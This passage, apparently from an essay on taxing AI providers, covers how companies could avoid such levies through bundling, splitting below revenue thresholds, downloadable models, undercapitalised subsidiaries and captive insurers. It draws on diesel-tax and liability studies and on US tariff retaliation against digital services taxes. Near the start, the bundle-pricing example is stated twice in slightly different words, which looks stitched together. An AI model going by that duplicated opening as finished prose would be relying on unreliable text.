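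The final price is harder to find when AI comes as part of something else. Suppose a software company sells an office suite for $30 a month and an AI assistant for $20, or both for $40. Accountants would normally divide the $40 in proportion to the separate prices, which makes the assistant's share

$40 × 20/(30 + 20) = $16.

Suppose a company sells an office suite for $30 and an AI assistant for $20, or both for $40. If the bundle's price is divided in proportion to the separate prices, the assistant's share is $16, and the 3% levy in Representative Casar's bill would be 48 cents. If the company cut the assistant's separate price to $2, the assistant's share would fall to $2.50 ($40 × 2/32) and the levy to 7.5 cents, though the customer would still pay $40 for the same bundle. Tax officials could instead use the price of a similar assistant from another company, but they would have to guess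 once every office suite includes an assistant and nobody sells one separately.

British gambling companies have a similar opportunity. From April 2027, a company that could turn £100 of online casino yield into sports betting yield would save £15 in duty. The accounting firm BDO expects that the new rates may lead operators to develop new products.

Faivre and Cen suggest that if a company markets a product as AI, the government could treat it as AI and tax all of the company's data centres. This would discourage exaggerated marketing, but a company could escape the tax by calling its assistant a "smart helper". In Bloomberg Government's article, Douglas Holtz-Eakin makes the more basic objection that governments can go on taxing income and consumption without deciding what AI is. That would solve the problem for general taxation, but would not help a government that wanted AI companies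 in particular to pay for AI-related harm.

A company could also avoid the charge by splitting into parts that each fall below the revenue threshold. Senator Sanders's bill sets the threshold at $200 million, so a company with $300 million in AI-related receipts could split into two with $150 million each. Tax law usually deals with this by adding up the revenue of all companies under common ownership, but that is less effective when different investors own the two halves.

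### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model privately without paying a provider. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on December 3.

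A small levy would not lead many customers to switch to downloaded models. Suppose a deployer pays a provider $100,000 a year, and running a downloaded model of similar quality would cost $115,000 in computers and staff. The deployer would switch only if the levy exceeded 15%, so at 1.1% it would stay. Some companies already find the downloaded model cheaper, though, and they would not pay the levy. Criminals have reason to avoid a provider that keeps records and can close their accounts, whether or not there is a levy.

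Suing the developer of a downloaded model may not work either. Tran gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free American model such as Meta's Llama. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, patients could probably sue the local company, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer would owe them anything.

Governments could instead charge the companies that rent out computers. Some cloud companies run downloaded models for their customers and bill by the token, much as providers do, so a revenue levy could treat them as providers. Others rent bare machines by the hour and may not know whether a customer is running a chatbot or forecasting the weather. A charge on every hour rented would apply to both uses, and customers could avoid it by renting machines in another country or buying their own.

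A charge on the chips themselves would also reach customers who own their machines. At 5%, the charge on a $30,000 chip would be $1,500. It would miss chips that companies had already bought and small models that run on an ordinary laptop. Like other flat charges, it could raise money but would do nothing to make models safer.

The charge on chips would also hurt research. A university laboratory that bought 100 of these chips would owe $150,000, enough to pay for a couple of researchers. Scientists outside the large companies depend on downloadable models because these can be examined and altered directly, including to study safety. Charging developers for each model they publish would hurt these scientists more, because a developer that earns nothing from a free model might stop publishing.

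One solution would be to treat the chip charge as an advance payment. A provider that owed $200 million under the revenue levy and had already paid $150 million through its chips would owe the remaining $50 million. Universities could claim refunds. The charge would then fall mainly on companies that run models without paying the levy. But refunds would invite false claims from companies that described ordinary commercial work as research.

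### What happened when American states taxed diesel higher up

The reason to collect the charge from a chip seller or provider instead of thousands of deployers is that evasion should be harder with a few large companies than with many small ones. American states have tested this idea with diesel. They tax diesel for road vehicles but generally not the nearly identical fuel used in furnaces and farm machinery. A dishonest seller can buy fuel as untaxed heating oil, sell it to truck drivers and keep the tax.

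Fuel passes from a large supplier to a distributor and then to a petrol station. Some states collected fuel tax from the stations and others from distributors or suppliers, and several moved collection up the chain over the years. *Does Tax-Collection Invariance Hold?* (Wojciech Kopczuk, Justin Marion, Erich Muehlegger and Joel Slemrod, 2016) uses these differences to study how the point of collection affected prices and revenue. In the simplest theory, the point of collection should not matter, as with the charge on a $20 subscription.

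The economists found that it mattered a good deal who the states collected the tax from. When states collected from distributors or suppliers instead of stations, a larger share of the tax showed up in the price at the pump, and the states raised more money.

Suppose diesel costs $1.00 a gallon before tax, the tax is 20 cents, and stations avoid it on a quarter of their sales. They pay an average of 15 cents a gallon, and competition pushes the price down to $1.15. If the state starts collecting from suppliers who pay in full, every station's fuel costs $1.20. The price and the state's revenue per gallon both rise by 5 cents, although the tax rate is the same. A higher price alone might have a cause other than evasion, but the rise in revenue would be harder to explain that way. The main caution is that states chose when to change their rules and may have tightened enforcement in other ways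 at the same time.

The study supports charging AI providers rather than their many deployers. It also shows that better collection can raise prices, because honest sellers no longer compete with tax evaders. But unlike diesel, which has to come from a supplier, a downloaded model can be copied endlessly without passing through any company that pays tax.

Another reform, introduced by the federal government in the 1990s, required sellers to dye the untaxed fuel red so that inspectors could spot it in a truck's tank. Marion and Muehlegger (2008), in *Measuring Illegal Activity and the Effects of Regulatory Innovation*, found that sales of taxed diesel rose by 26% afterwards, while sales of heating oil fell by a similar amount. A government can't mark a chip's calculations this way, so if it exempted research, it would have to rely on records and audits.

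### Shifting the liability elsewhere

A provider facing liability can require deployers to indemnify it for whatever it owes to victims. A third party can still sue the provider, and the indemnity is worth only as much as the deployer can pay. A bank's indemnity shifts far more of the cost than a small deployer's, but a bank can bargain over it.

A company can escape the charge more effectively by putting its risky business in a subsidiary with little money. In the insurance example, provider B expects ten accidents a year, costing $10 million in total, and could prevent eight of them with a check that costs $2 million. Suppose B sells the agent through a subsidiary that holds $1 million and passes its profits to B each month. The subsidiary can lose only $1 million, so it will not spend $2 million on the check. The ten victims would share $1 million, and B could start another subsidiary.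 Courts sometimes make a parent company pay in such cases, but usually only if it has seriously abused the arrangement.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980. American courts had become more willing to make companies pay for diseases that appeared years after workers were exposed to dangerous substances. They based the estimate on a comparison of industries with different levels of such hazards.

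Their evidence is indirect, because small companies may have multiplied in hazardous industries for other reasons, such as lighter regulation. *The Limits of Limited Liability*, by Pat Akey and Ian Appel (2021), tests the use of subsidiaries more directly. It found that after a 1998 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to charge parent companies for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution, the affected subsidiaries' toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9%. Emissions seem to have risen because the subsidiaries spent less on controlling pollution, not because they produced more.

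AI companies have somewhat less to gain from disappearing than a chemical company whose workers fall ill 20 years later, because damage such as a wrecked server is obvious at once. The developer of a leading model would also be hard to hide, because the model needs billions of dollars of computing power. The risk that a company will disappear is greater with deployers, and when a provider licenses its model to a subsidiary to sell.

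A law could make the parent company liable for any subsidiary that sells its models. The parent might respond by licensing the models to an independent company, which would have just as little money as the subsidiary but fall outside the rule. Requiring insurance for every agent, whoever sells it, would close more of this gap.

A provider could also escape part of the charge through a captive insurer, which is an insurer that a company owns to cover its own risks. Companies often have good reasons to set one up, for example when ordinary insurers exclude AI. But suppose provider B pays premiums into a captive until the captive holds $20 million, then borrows $15 million back. If B goes bankrupt, the captive can't recover the loan and victims have $5 million to share. Regulators can forbid such loans and make the captive keep its money in safe assets. Requiring an outside policy that pays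 first, as suggested earlier, would also help.

### Retaliation from the United States

Most of the largest AI providers are American, so they can ask the US government for help if another country imposes a charge. Taxes on digital services have already caused such disputes. American officials argue that these taxes discriminate against American companies, partly because the revenue thresholds exempt most local companies. Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, the United States can impose tariffs on countries whose policies it considers unfair.

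In 2020 the United States responded to France's digital services tax by announcing a 25% tariff on about $1.3 billion of French goods, including cosmetics and handbags. In 2021 it announced tariffs on goods from Britain and five other countries over similar taxes. It suspended all of these tariffs before collecting anything. The British tariff covered about $887 million of goods, so at 25% it would have cost about $222 million a year if trade had not fallen. A 1.1% levy on, say, $5 billion of AI sales in Britain would raise $55 million. If it provoked the same tariff, exporters of unrelated goods could lose several times what the government gained.

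A threat of tariffs can be enough to get a tax dropped. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% digital services tax. Canada dropped the tax two days later, just before the first payments were due. India abolished the last of its similar taxes the same year. But Britain kept its 2% tax when it reached a trade deal with the United States in May 2025.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could not use emergency economic powers to impose tariffs, but the ruling did not affect Section 301. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said new investigations under that law were expected to cover digital services taxes, among other subjects.

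Mistral's proposed European levy would be a natural target for American retaliation. It would apply to Mistral too, which weakens the claim of discrimination, but American companies would probably pay most of it. In December 2025 Greer's office named Mistral among the European companies that might face fees or restrictions in return for Europe's treatment of American technology firms. A country that wanted to lower the risk could charge every provider from the first dollar of revenue, though this would burden its own start-ups. It could also require insurance, which would be harder to portray as a tax on American companies if local ones had to buy it on the same terms. The proposals in Congress do not face this obstacle, because the United States can charge its own providers without provoking a trade dispute.
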